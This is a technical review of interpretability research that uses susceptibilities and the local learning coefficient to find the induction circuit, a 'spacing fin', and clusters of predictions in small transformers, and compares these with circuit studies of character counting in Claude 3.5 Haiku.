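The LLC is the average rise in loss over the cloud, multiplied by nβ. Suppose again that the loss is ½aw² for a single weight. Without the distance penalty, w has a variance of 1/(nβa), so the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) and the LLC is ½. The steepness a cancels out because a steeper loss confines the weight to a narrower range.

Ten such weights would have an LLC of 5. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing, and one whose effect grows as w⁴ adds ¼. The LLC is therefore a kind of count of the weights that the data constrain, with partly constrained weights counting for less.

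If only C's weights vary, C's LLC is nβ times the average of φ_C. The susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which C's LLC changes as the data shift, up to a constant factor. This is approximate because the LLC for the shifted data would use the loss on those data, while φ_C always uses the original loss.

This gives the measure a basis in learning theory, because the LLC governs how well a Bayesian model generalises from large amounts of data. But this basis doesn't establish that components with similar susceptibilities work together.

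### How the measure differs from ablation

Zero ablation makes one large change to a component's output and measures the resulting loss on each token. Susceptibility uses many small changes to the component's weights, favours those that keep the overall loss low, and measures which tokens' losses vary with the damage these changes cause. A head could therefore be important for a token by one measure but not the other.

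Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with its change in loss after zero ablation, for two attention heads on samples of computer code and mathematics problems. The correlation was negligible. In a legal text, repeated phrases stood out in one head's positive susceptibilities but not in the ablation results. The researchers also found no consistent relation between a token's negative susceptibility and whether the head directly raises that token's logit.

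They conclude that susceptibilities contain information that ablation doesn't. This may be right, but a measure that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly with ablation. Zero ablation is also an imperfect standard, partly because backup heads can compensate for it. Small weight changes might trigger less of this compensation.

One later study suggests that responses sampled with SGLD are at least more consistent than ablation. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) ranked components on synthetic text and again on natural text. The typical correlation between the two rankings was 0.89 for the sampled responses and 0.35 for zero ablation. This consistency doesn't show that the rankings are accurate, because a measure that only reflected the number of weights in each component would give the same ranking every time.

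### The cost of sampling each component separately

Every component needs its own SGLD chains, because φ_C is defined by varying that component's weights alone. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of analysing one version of a model as approximately

m × N × (T + kF),

where m is the number of components, N is the number of draws (around 100), T is the cost of one training step, k is the number of datasets and F is the cost of running the model once on a batch of text.

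Even for models with 3 million parameters, the per-token analysis took about 200 A100 GPU-hours per model, with 16 GPUs running for 50 hours to cover four models trained from different random starting points. For the larger Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which each have 384 attention heads, Baker and colleagues report costs of about $2,000 and $5,000. They suggest that studying only some of the heads could reduce these costs considerably.

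The computation is easier to justify for studying many behaviours than for one, because the same draws give responses to every token the researcher records. A circuit search has to be repeated for each behaviour. But a larger matrix is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues don't expect PCA alone to find interesting structure in larger models, and they leave open whether more sophisticated analysis will.

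## The induction circuit recovered from response patterns

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on a model so small that earlier researchers had already worked out what most of its attention heads do. This let them check whether response patterns would separate the heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases, from the other heads.

### How the circuit works

Suppose a patent has used the phrase "Prior Art" once and has now reached the word "Prior" again. An induction circuit predicts "Art" as follows:

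1. At the first "Art", a previous-token head in layer 0 attends one position back, to "Prior". It adds a record to the residual stream at "Art" that the token before it was "Prior".
2. At the second "Prior", an induction head in layer 1 forms a query that matches any position whose record contains "Prior".
3. The match is the first "Art". The induction head attends to it and raises the probability that "Art" comes next.

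The model doesn't need to have memorised the phrase, because the circuit only matches tokens within the text. The circuit needs two layers, since heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use one another's output. GPT-2 small uses both previous-token heads and induction heads to detect the repeated name in the indirect-object task.

The link between the two heads is an example of K-composition, so named because the earlier head's output affects the later head's keys. Researchers can measure it from the trained weights alone. If W_OV is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, and W_QK is the matrix that determines how the later head matches queries to keys, the score is

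‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the later head's keys depend strongly on the directions that the earlier head writes to.

### What was already known about the model

The model comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It has about 3 million parameters, with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. It processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time and has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, about a tenth of GPT-2's. Training took about 50,000 steps on text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, scientific papers, legal opinions, code and other sources. Each head's label gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

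Hoogland and colleagues used attention patterns and composition scores to identify two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, and two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues classified the remaining heads in a follow-up paper, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024). They replaced each head's output with its average, found the 1,000 predictions that worsened most across 100,000 samples of text, and looked for what those predictions had in common.

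One head, 0:5, attends almost entirely to the current token, and its role remained unclear. The other 11 are multigram heads, which store common sequences such as "Chamber of Commerce", sometimes with a gap in the middle, as in "prevent … from". Three of these, 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, help complete pairs such as brackets, quotation marks and "neither … nor".

### The principal components

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and estimated every head's susceptibility to each token. For each layer, they built a response matrix with eight columns, standardised the columns and ran PCA.

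| Component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word segmentation |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching, less clearly |

PC1 has similar loadings on every head. Word endings, closing brackets and repeated phrases tend to score high on it, while spaces and the beginnings of words score low. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to divide text into words, which is a nontrivial task because its small vocabulary splits "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength". PC1 doesn't seem to simply rank tokens from easy to hard, because susceptibilities correlated very little with the tokens' losses. But a pattern shared by all the heads can't divide them into modules, and some of it may come from the all-weights average that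 the estimate adds to every column.

PC2 separates the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. Its loadings are positive on heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0 and 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1, and negative on the others. Many word endings lie at the positive end of PC2 and many induction patterns at the negative end. Baker and colleagues define an induction pattern as a pair of tokens that occurred earlier in the same text and isn't a common pair in general. For these patterns, PC2 lowers the susceptibilities of the heads with positive loadings and raises those of the others. A negative susceptibility means expression, so the researchers conclude that the induction circuit expresses repeated phrases and the other heads suppress them. For word endings the roles are reversed.

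"Expresses" is a relative term here, because a head's full response also includes the much larger PC1, on which repeated phrases score positive. In patents, the susceptibilities of the layer 1 multigram heads shifted towards suppression on induction patterns. Those of 1:6, an induction head, shifted the same way but less. For a multigram head, a positive value here may only mean that it helps less with copying an unusual phrase than with the average token.

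PC3 is harder to interpret. Closing brackets score strongly negative on it in both layers, and the five heads with positive loadings include all three pair-completing heads, but also 1:4, which specialises in set phrases and text that follows quotations. Baker and colleagues suggest that some of 1:4's patterns, such as the slashes in a web address, resemble brackets, but they also say that its positive loading may come from other patterns in PC3.

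### How much a small component can show

In layer 1, PC2 accounts for less than half of one percent of the variance. To see what this means for finding modules, suppose PC1 has exactly equal loadings on all eight heads. The average correlation r between two heads then satisfies

1 + 7r = 8 × (PC1's share of the variance),

which gives about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. Software that groups components by their raw correlations, as WGCNA does with genes, would probably put every head in a layer into a single module. The induction circuit becomes visible only in what remains after PC1.

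PC2, however, accounts for much of the variance that PC1 leaves. This remainder is 4.66% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.86% in layer 1, and PC2 accounts for 39% and 45% of it, respectively. If the remainder were spread evenly over the other seven components, each would have about 14%. PC3 has 16% in layer 0 and 13% in layer 1, so its size gives little reason to single it out, which fits with its less clear interpretation.

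The match between PC2 and the known heads is also unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so a random division would match the known one in a given layer less than 1% of the time, and both layers match.

That calculation counts 0:5 as part of the circuit, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the other four heads. The idealised circuit has no current-token head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found that 0:5's composition with the layer 1 multigram heads rose dramatically during training and then fell, but they did not fully understand what the head does. George Wang and colleagues state in their 2025 study that they define the circuit to include it. The head may be a real participant that the earlier work didn't recognise, or PC2 may have grouped an unrelated head with the others. Path patching from 0:5 into the induction heads would help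 to show which is true.

### Four training runs

The best evidence for PC2 comes from repeating the analysis on three more models, trained in the same way from different random starting points. The circuit developed in different heads each time:

| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
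| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Baker and colleagues report that in all four runs, the heads with positive loadings on PC2 were those of the induction circuit. A quirk of one model or a fault tied to particular head numbers wouldn't produce this result. Random error in the SGLD sampling is also unlikely to explain it, because the researchers sampled around each model separately. They also repeated the analysis of the original model with ten different samples of tokens, and the principal components barely changed.

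A second check gave a more mixed result. It used susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 points in training, rather than to single tokens in the finished model, and analysed both layers together. PC2 now accounted for 10.76% of the variance, with a strong positive loading on 0:1 and negative loadings on all six layer 1 multigram heads. The induction heads stood out on PC3 instead, with loadings opposite in sign to that of 0:5. This supports separating multigram heads from induction heads, as Baker and colleagues say, but it doesn't support grouping previous-token, current-token and induction heads into one module, since no single component grouped them together.

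### Both layers together

The same problem appears when the finished model's 16 heads are all put in one response matrix. George Wang and colleagues ran PCA on a 260,000-row matrix of this kind. PC1 accounted for 95.19% of the variance and PC2 for 2.62%. The PC2 loadings were broadly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1. The previous-token and current-token heads had the largest loadings in layer 0, and the induction heads had the loadings closest to zero in layer 1. The other three runs had the same pattern.

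The main contrast in this PC2 is therefore between the layers. Grouping heads by the sign of their loadings would put the previous-token heads with the layer 0 multigram heads, and the induction heads with the layer 1 multigram heads. The circuit still affects the loadings, since its heads have more positive loadings than the others in their layer. If, for example, the loadings were 0.4 for circuit heads and 0.2 for the others in layer 0, and −0.1 and −0.3 in layer 1, subtracting each layer's average would leave only the circuit heads with positive loadings. But an analyst would need a reason from outside the loadings to compare heads only within their layer.

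The separate analyses avoid this difficulty by never comparing the layers directly. But the overall sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so positive loadings in two separate analyses don't by themselves connect 0:1 to 1:6. The researcher has to make that connection from the text, using the fact that PC2 separates word endings from induction patterns in both layers. This extra step is a reasonable way to match groups across layers.

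### Whether the method finds the circuit

Baker and colleagues write that "structural inference finds the induction circuit". The analysis succeeded, and it could have failed, because the response matrix contained no information about which heads belonged to the circuit. But they already knew about the circuit when they interpreted the components, and induction patterns were one of six categories of token they had chosen in advance. An analyst without this knowledge would have had only eight loadings per layer and lists of high- and low-scoring tokens. They might well have noticed the repeated phrases, but would have had no obvious reason to prefer a component that accounted for 0.39% of the variance.

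Wang, Hoogland and colleagues had already separated these heads without susceptibilities, by estimating each head's local learning coefficient throughout training and clustering the resulting curves. In layer 1, four clustering algorithms consistently separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. Clusters fitted to one run also mostly worked on the other three, although in one case they misclassified a previous-token head as a current-token head. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, so this method relied on human judgement too. PCA on single tokens adds a description of the text that goes with each group of heads.

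In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, Baker and colleagues make a narrower claim, that the method "separates functional modules such as multigram and induction heads". The evidence supports this claim better. When the researcher analyses each layer separately, PC2 recovers the circuit's heads, though head 0:5 is a doubtful case, but not the connections between them.

In this model, information can only pass from layer 0 to layer 1, so any connection between 0:1 and 1:6 must run in that direction. But the loadings don't show whether the two heads are connected, or whether 0:1 affects the later head's queries, its keys or the information it copies. Composition scores and path patching address these questions. For example, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used path patching on the bracket-matching head 1:5 and found that it came to rely on the layer 0 multigram heads for nested brackets but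 hardly needed them for simple ones. PC3 includes 1:5 and one of those heads, 0:7, but can't show this dependence.

PC2 also doesn't show what each head does. It puts 0:1, which looks one token back, on the same side as 1:6, which looks for an earlier match. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, are also on the same side, although they aren't interchangeable. Ablating 1:6 did the most damage to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, such as in code, while the patterns that depended most on 1:7 were less syntactic.

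### The circuit's development during training

Hoogland and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training, so researchers can compare how the response pattern and the circuit grew. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, in about 900 steps, and then longer common sequences. Previous-token heads began to form between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

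George Wang and colleagues compared when the responses changed with when three direct measures of the circuit changed. The first is the composition score between the previous-token and induction heads. The second is the prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly a head attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. The third is the in-context learning score, the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th, which falls as the model makes better use of earlier text.

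| Measure | When it changes |
|---|---|
| K-composition score | Rises gradually from about step 2,000, with a change of slope near step 8,500 |
| Prefix-matching score | Rises mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000 |
| In-context learning score | Falls mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000 |
| Average susceptibility to induction patterns | Rises slowly from about step 2,000, then rapidly from shortly before step 10,000 |
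| PC2's share of the variance among induction patterns | Rises from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500 |

The responses begin to change at about the same time as the composition score, thousands of steps before the induction heads attend to the right tokens. Their rapid rise coincides with the change in the model's behaviour. We would expect this timing if the responses reflect the circuit's construction. The early change is weaker evidence than the rapid rise, because the model was also learning common sequences at step 2,000, which could have changed how the heads respond to repeated phrases. A stronger test than comparing timings within one run would be to change the training data to speed up or delay the circuit, and check whether the responses shift with it.

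Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found that one of the two induction heads, 1:7, formed several thousand steps before the other, 1:6. They ablated each head in turn and tracked the in-context learning score that the model could achieve with the other. Both heads formed while the average susceptibility was rising, so that curve alone would suggest a single transition.

George Wang and colleagues also used UMAP to visualise the development. This method plots high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Each point is one token in its context, placed by the susceptibilities of all 16 heads. Because PC1 accounts for nearly all the variance, the points form a long, thin shape, which the researchers call the rainbow serpent after the colours they gave to different kinds of token. At step 9,000 the induction patterns are mixed in with the rest. By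 step 17,500 the shape has thickened, and the induction patterns form a band along one side, opposite the word endings.

UMAP can distort distances and produce clusters that aren't there, but PCA confirms the change, since PC2's share of the variance among induction patterns nearly triples between the two pictures. The other three runs ended with a similar arrangement of tokens, even though different heads made up the circuit in each. The arrangement therefore seems more consistent across models than the role of any particular head.

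## Space counting, a structure found without a circuit

Baker and colleagues already knew about the induction circuit when they found its heads in the response patterns. In the same 3-million-parameter model, George Wang and colleagues noticed a structure related to runs of spaces, which nobody had been looking for. They call it the spacing fin for its shape in a UMAP plot.

### How the fin forms

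As before, each point in the picture is one token in its context, placed according to its 16 susceptibilities. UMAP first links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original 16 dimensions, with stronger links between closer points. It then arranges the points in three dimensions, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. The researcher chooses the number of neighbours, here 45.

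George Wang and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets, or 260,000 in total. About 42,000 were spacing tokens, which contain only spaces, newlines, tabs and similar characters. The researchers drew the map at four points in training:

| Step | Where the spacing tokens lie |
|---|---|
| 900 | Evenly along the long, thin body |
| 9,000 | Mostly near one end, with one cluster detached from the body |
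| 17,500 | The cluster has joined the body near the ordinary single spaces |
| 49,900 | It has also joined a region of newlines, and now forms the fin |

Tokens in the fin come after other spacing tokens, and most are spaces at the end of a run of spaces. On average, the farther a token lies from the body, the longer the run before it. Some tokens on the rim follow hundreds of spaces, and the longest run in the sample was 665. The researchers added token types and run lengths as colours only after running UMAP, so these labels can't have created the gradient.

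The models from all four training runs developed a fin, but the cluster detached from the body in only two of them. George Wang and colleagues studied the other three models less closely than the first and don't know why the models differ.

The fin is the paper's main example of how module finding and circuit discovery could complement each other. A circuit search would probably have missed it, because few researchers would have thought to start from long runs of spaces, and there was no obvious small set of heads to test. Now that the fin is known, the paper proposes it as a target for mechanistic study.

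As of December 2026, there seems to be no published circuit for the fin. *Patterning*, a later study by two of the same researchers, shrank it and grew a similar one for closing braces by changing the training text, but doesn't explain how either works.

### Whether the shape is real

Biologists use UMAP to map cells by the activity of their genes. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that these maps are too distorted for exploring data. In their tests, a cell typically kept fewer than 14 of its 30 nearest neighbours when the data was mapped. Changing UMAP's setting for the number of neighbours could move clusters apart or merge them. Some settings broke a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, into separate pieces. Chari and Pachter also wrote a program that arranged cells in the shape of an elephant, and by their measures of distance the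 elephant was about as faithful to the data as UMAP.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that UMAP isn't designed to preserve distances. They found that neighbours on the map were cells of the same type more than 90% of the time for UMAP and less than 62% of the time for the elephant. They recommend using such maps to form hypotheses, then testing these in the original data.

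George Wang and colleagues cite Chari and Pachter's criticism. As a precaution, they redrew the maps with the neighbour setting at values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed anything that didn't appear every time. The cluster at step 9,000 stayed detached when they raised the setting from 45 to 125. Reducing 16 dimensions to three should also cause less distortion than reducing thousands of genes to two.

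They also made one check that doesn't depend on UMAP. They averaged each head's susceptibility over all spacing tokens that follow at least a given number of others, and the averages changed as this minimum rose from 1 to 80. This is good evidence that responses vary with run length, but weaker evidence of a smooth gradient, because the groups overlap. A space that follows 80 others belongs to every group, so neighbouring averages are bound to be similar. Predicting run length from the 16 susceptibilities and measuring the error on new text would be more informative.

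The fin doesn't appear in the first three principal components, where its tokens form a dense cluster inside the body. George Wang and colleagues infer that the information that separates the fin lies in the fourth component and beyond, which together account for only 1.6% of the variance. Noise from the SGLD sampling could make up much of this remainder, but noise shouldn't vary with the length of a run of spaces. The term that the susceptibility estimate adds to every head's column is also unlikely to explain the fin, since it should mostly move points along PC1.

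The detached cluster is less certain than the gradient. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists exaggerated differences between clusters among UMAP's known faults, and the cluster never detached in two of the four models. Measuring the gap between the cluster and the body in the original 16 dimensions would help settle whether they are really separate.

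The fin may also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. This model's small tokenizer often makes a space its own token. In the sample of computer code, spacing tokens were the most common of the eight kinds the researchers tracked. *TokSuite* (2025) describes how other tokenizers treat spaces differently. Some shorten every run of spaces to a single space, which leaves nothing to count. Others have single tokens for runs of various lengths, so a model could recognise eight spaces from one token. George Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tokenizer probably makes the fin more prominent. The fin can still be real in this model, but it may not appear in models with other tokenizers.

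### Whether the model counts

George Wang and colleagues suggest that the model develops structure "for differentiating spacing tokens from one another and counting them". Their evidence supports the differentiating much better than the counting, because other things change with the length of a run:

- After 50 spaces, another space is probably easy to predict, so the responses might reflect how predictable the token is.
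- A head that averages over the last ten tokens would respond differently after three spaces than after nine, without keeping a count. It would not distinguish 20 spaces from 200.
- A token that follows 665 spaces must come late in the text, so the responses might reflect its position.

Researchers calculate susceptibilities by varying the model's weights, and the model itself never uses them. So even if the 16 numbers gave the exact length of every run, this wouldn't show that the model's activations contain a count.

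A model can also contain information about a count without using it properly. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times a word appeared in a list. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 when the word "apple" appeared ten times. Yet a linear probe (a regression on the model's activations) recovered the right number almost perfectly in every layer after the embedding. An MLP block near the end of the model introduced the wrong answer, and ablating it changed the answer. But the probe has the same weakness as the fin. Each extra "apple" made the prompt longer, so the probe may have detected the prompt's length rather than a count.

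A good first test of the fin would be behavioural: checking whether the small model, given a program whose previous lines begin with eight spaces, predicts that the next run will also stop after eight. If it does, researchers would have a behaviour that depends on the count and could look for the heads responsible. If the model has only learned that spaces tend to follow spaces, a counting mechanism isn't needed to explain the fin.

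### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a mechanistic account of a similar skill. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed maximum width. In the main example, the current line has 42 characters, the maximum is 50 and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline.

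They traced the decision through four stages:

1. **Counting the characters.** Several heads in the first layer attend to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. Together they estimate the count as the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, with a correction for longer or shorter tokens. The combined output of five heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers bring this to 0.97.
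2. **Storing the count.** The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, almost all of it within six dimensions. A straight line would either need a huge range of values or put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart.
3. **Comparing it with the width.** A similar curve represents the width of earlier lines. "Boundary heads" rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head attend to the earlier newline when the current line is nearly full. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish them.
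4. **Checking the next word.** Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in directions at right angles to each other. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional part of the activations had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline. The researchers could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average for a different count.

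They also used the mechanism to cause errors. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", which marks sections in code diffs. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example drew these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction of a newline, even though the line was no longer than before. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect on the prediction, and the few that seriously disrupted it were mostly code symbols.

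Gurnee and colleagues' account has gaps. For example, they didn't work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. The model's count is also approximate, with a typical error of about five characters, so the small model could be counting in the same sense without telling 40 spaces from 41. But they identified which activations hold the count, which heads compute it and which prediction depends on it, and none of this is known for the fin.

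### What researchers had to choose first

Gurnee and colleagues first had to choose a behaviour and create text for which they knew the right answer. They removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters. They also relied on a dictionary of 10 million learned features.

The researchers needed the features, because they had made little progress with probes and patching alone. Features that responded to different ranges of characters led them to discover that the model represents the current count separately from the line width and stores the width only at newlines. An unsupervised method therefore did help this circuit study, but it grouped patterns of activation rather than responses to changes in the weights.

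George Wang and colleagues needed much less in advance. They chose the 16 heads, a sample of text and the eight kinds of token to colour, but had no particular behaviour in mind. There is some precedent for finding a task without choosing it first. Gurnee and colleagues note that Eric Michaud and colleagues clustered a 70-million-parameter model's predictions by their gradients, and that line-breaking in fixed-width text was one of the 400 largest clusters.

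Researchers can also start with a circuit and then look for data that activates it. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, first asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words. They found three heads in one layer whose combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. The heads compare position with target length using much the same geometry as Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then built probes from the layer's attention output and ran them on a large, unlabelled collection of text. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and space-padded cells in text tables.

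The tables are the closest known case to the fin, because the model has to predict when a run of spaces will end. They don't explain the fin, which comes from a two-layer model with no MLP blocks. Still, most of the character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku happens in the attention heads of its first two layers, so a small attention-only model might do something similar. Researchers could check whether any first-layer heads in the two-layer model attend to the token immediately before a run of spaces, and whether ablating those heads changes where the model predicts the run will end.

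## Clusters of predictions, compared with learned features and turned into circuits

George Wang and colleagues spotted the spacing fin by looking at a plot. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm instead in *Towards Spectroscopy*. In Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, they found 510 clusters of predictions to which the model's components respond in similar ways.

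Gordon and colleagues group predictions, which are the rows of the response matrix, whereas a module is a group of components, which are its columns. A cluster of predictions can reveal a pattern in the text that the model responds to distinctively, but it does not show which components work together on that pattern.

### How the clustering works

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in total, and estimated the susceptibility of 32 components to each token. They standardised the columns, then subtracted each row's average to remove what all the components' responses share. They equate this shared pattern with the first principal component, which accounts for 71% of the variance in Pythia-14M and would otherwise dominate the distances between rows. The subtraction should also remove much of the term that the susceptibility estimate adds to every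 column.

They then linked every prediction to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving closer pairs stronger links. A good cluster has strong links inside it and weak links to everything else, which conductance measures:

conductance of a set = weight of the links leaving the set / total link weight of its members.

A link inside the set counts twice in the total, once for each end. If the set has more than half of the graph's link weight, the denominator is instead the total for the predictions outside it.

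Suppose predictions A, B and C are all linked to one another, as are D, E and F, and one more link joins C to D. Every link has a weight of 1. The members of {A, B, C} have 2, 2 and 3 links, or 7 in total, and one link leaves the set, so its conductance is 1/7, or 0.14. The total for {A, B, D} is also 7, but five links leave the set, so its conductance is 5/7, or 0.71. In a large graph, a random set has a conductance close to 1 because nearly all its links leave it.

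There are too many possible sets to check, so the algorithm grows clusters from single predictions:

1. Pick a prediction at random as the seed.
2. Simulate a random walk along the links that jumps back to the seed with a probability of 0.1% at each step. Rank predictions by how often the walk visits them. About 10,000 get a rank.
3. Find the point in the ranking where the predictions above it have the lowest conductance as a set.
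4. If that set contains more than 99% of the ranked predictions, treat them all as part of the main body of the data and set them aside. If it has fewer than 20 members, discard the seed. Otherwise, save it as a cluster and set its members aside.
5. Repeat with a new seed until fewer than 0.1% of predictions remain.

Unlike in ICA, the researcher doesn't choose the number of clusters, but that number still depends on these settings. The published algorithm sets no upper limit on conductance, so a poorly separated set can become a cluster. The clusters average 976 predictions, so together they cover at most 64% of the sample.

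### One token in several clusters, several tokens in one

If the clusters only reflected which token came next, a table of tokens would do just as well. Gordon and colleagues show that the same token can appear in different clusters, depending on its role:

| Token | Role in one cluster | Role in another |
|---|---|---|
| * | Multiplication | Marking italics |
| ( | Opening a function's argument, as in f(x) | Opening a multiple-choice option, as in (a) |
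| $ | Starting a LaTeX formula | Ending one |
| 00 | Minutes in a time | Part of a hexadecimal number |

Different tokens can also share a cluster. One cluster contains the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign. Another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

Some splits have a less clear explanation. The full list includes several clusters for the word "and" whose descriptions are almost the same, such as "after comma in scientific/technical lists" and "after list items in scientific/technical text". Many other clusters contain a single token in a fixed phrase, such as "States" after "United".

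A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them. They also checked 30 predictions from each of 12 clusters. More than 90% of the predictions fitted the description in seven clusters, and fewer than 75% fitted in only one. This is encouraging, but the researchers picked only some of the 12 clusters at random. Two of the 510 clusters have no clear description.

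Small changes to the model's weights affect predictions of the two kinds of asterisk differently. Gordon and colleagues take this split as a sign of "distinct computational mechanisms", but the evidence doesn't establish that, because the difference could arise even if both kinds of prediction rely on mostly the same mechanisms. Similarly, in the phantom specialization that Bayat Makou and colleagues describe, circuits looked different but did the same job.

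The same caution applies to what Gordon and colleagues call networks of linked clusters. In HTML, for example, there are clusters for the bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, attributes such as "class", and the closing tag. The researchers imagine an arrow from one cluster to another if predictions in the first often occur in the contexts of predictions in the second. These arrows describe the order of patterns in the text but, unlike the connections in a circuit, they don't show that the model passes information from one step to the next.

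### Why predictions with similar causes respond alike

Baker and colleagues had suggested that each row of the response matrix mixes the effects of simpler patterns in the data, called modes. Gordon and colleagues define the modes by applying a singular value decomposition (SVD) to the table of q(y|x), the true probability that token y follows context x. The SVD breaks this table into modes, each of which pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens and has a strength called a singular value.

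They illustrate this with three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If the two are equally likely in the third context, the table is:

| Next token | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Newline | 0 | 1 | ½ |

It has two modes. The overall mode, with a singular value of 0.71, gives equal weight to both next tokens and to all three contexts. The contrast mode, with a singular value of 0.58, contrasts capitalised words with newlines and context 1 with context 2. It gives context 3 no weight because that context doesn't favour either next token.

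Let v_α(x) be the weight of context x in mode α, and u_β(y) the weight of token y in mode β. The prediction of y after x then has a weight on each pair of modes:

s_αβ(xy) = v_α(x) u_β(y).

If χ_xy is the list of all components' susceptibilities to that prediction, Gordon and colleagues show that

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄,

where the sum runs over all pairs of modes, χ_αβ is the model's response to one pair, and χ̄ is the same for every prediction. This follows in two steps. The loss on a single prediction is a weighted sum of parts, one for each pair of modes, with the weights s_αβ(xy). A susceptibility is minus a covariance with that loss, and the covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the same weights carry over.

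The weights depend only on the data, while the responses χ_αβ depend on the model. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, meaning that their weights are similar, their susceptibilities will be similar too. But predictions with similar susceptibilities don't always have similar reasons behind them, because they may differ only in a mode that the model hasn't learned to respond to.

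The equation holds for any model, including an untrained one, so it can't by itself show that a model has learned anything. Researchers also can't calculate the modes of real text, because nobody knows q(y|x) for the many contexts that occur only once. Gordon and colleagues therefore propose modes as a possible explanation for the clusters, and they haven't measured which mode, if any, explains a given cluster.

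They expect a cluster to form when its predictions all have a large weight on the same mode, that is, on a pair with α = β. Their own example doesn't fit this neatly. The weights for the two predictable cases are:

| Prediction | Overall with overall | Contrast with contrast | Overall context, contrast token | Contrast context, overall token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word after context 1 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
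| Newline after context 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.71 | −0.87 |

The two predictions' weights differ only where the modes don't match. If the matched pairs alone determined the clusters, capitalised words and newlines after a full stop would be in the same cluster, but in Pythia-14M they are in separate ones. The mixed pairs must also matter in a case like this, so we can't assume that each cluster corresponds to one mode.

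### Half the clusters match a learned feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild another model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few of them for each input. Like the clusters, SAE features often correspond to patterns such as opening brackets in function calls. Because SAEs learn from activations and the clusters come from changes to the weights, agreement between them would suggest that neither is an artefact of its method.

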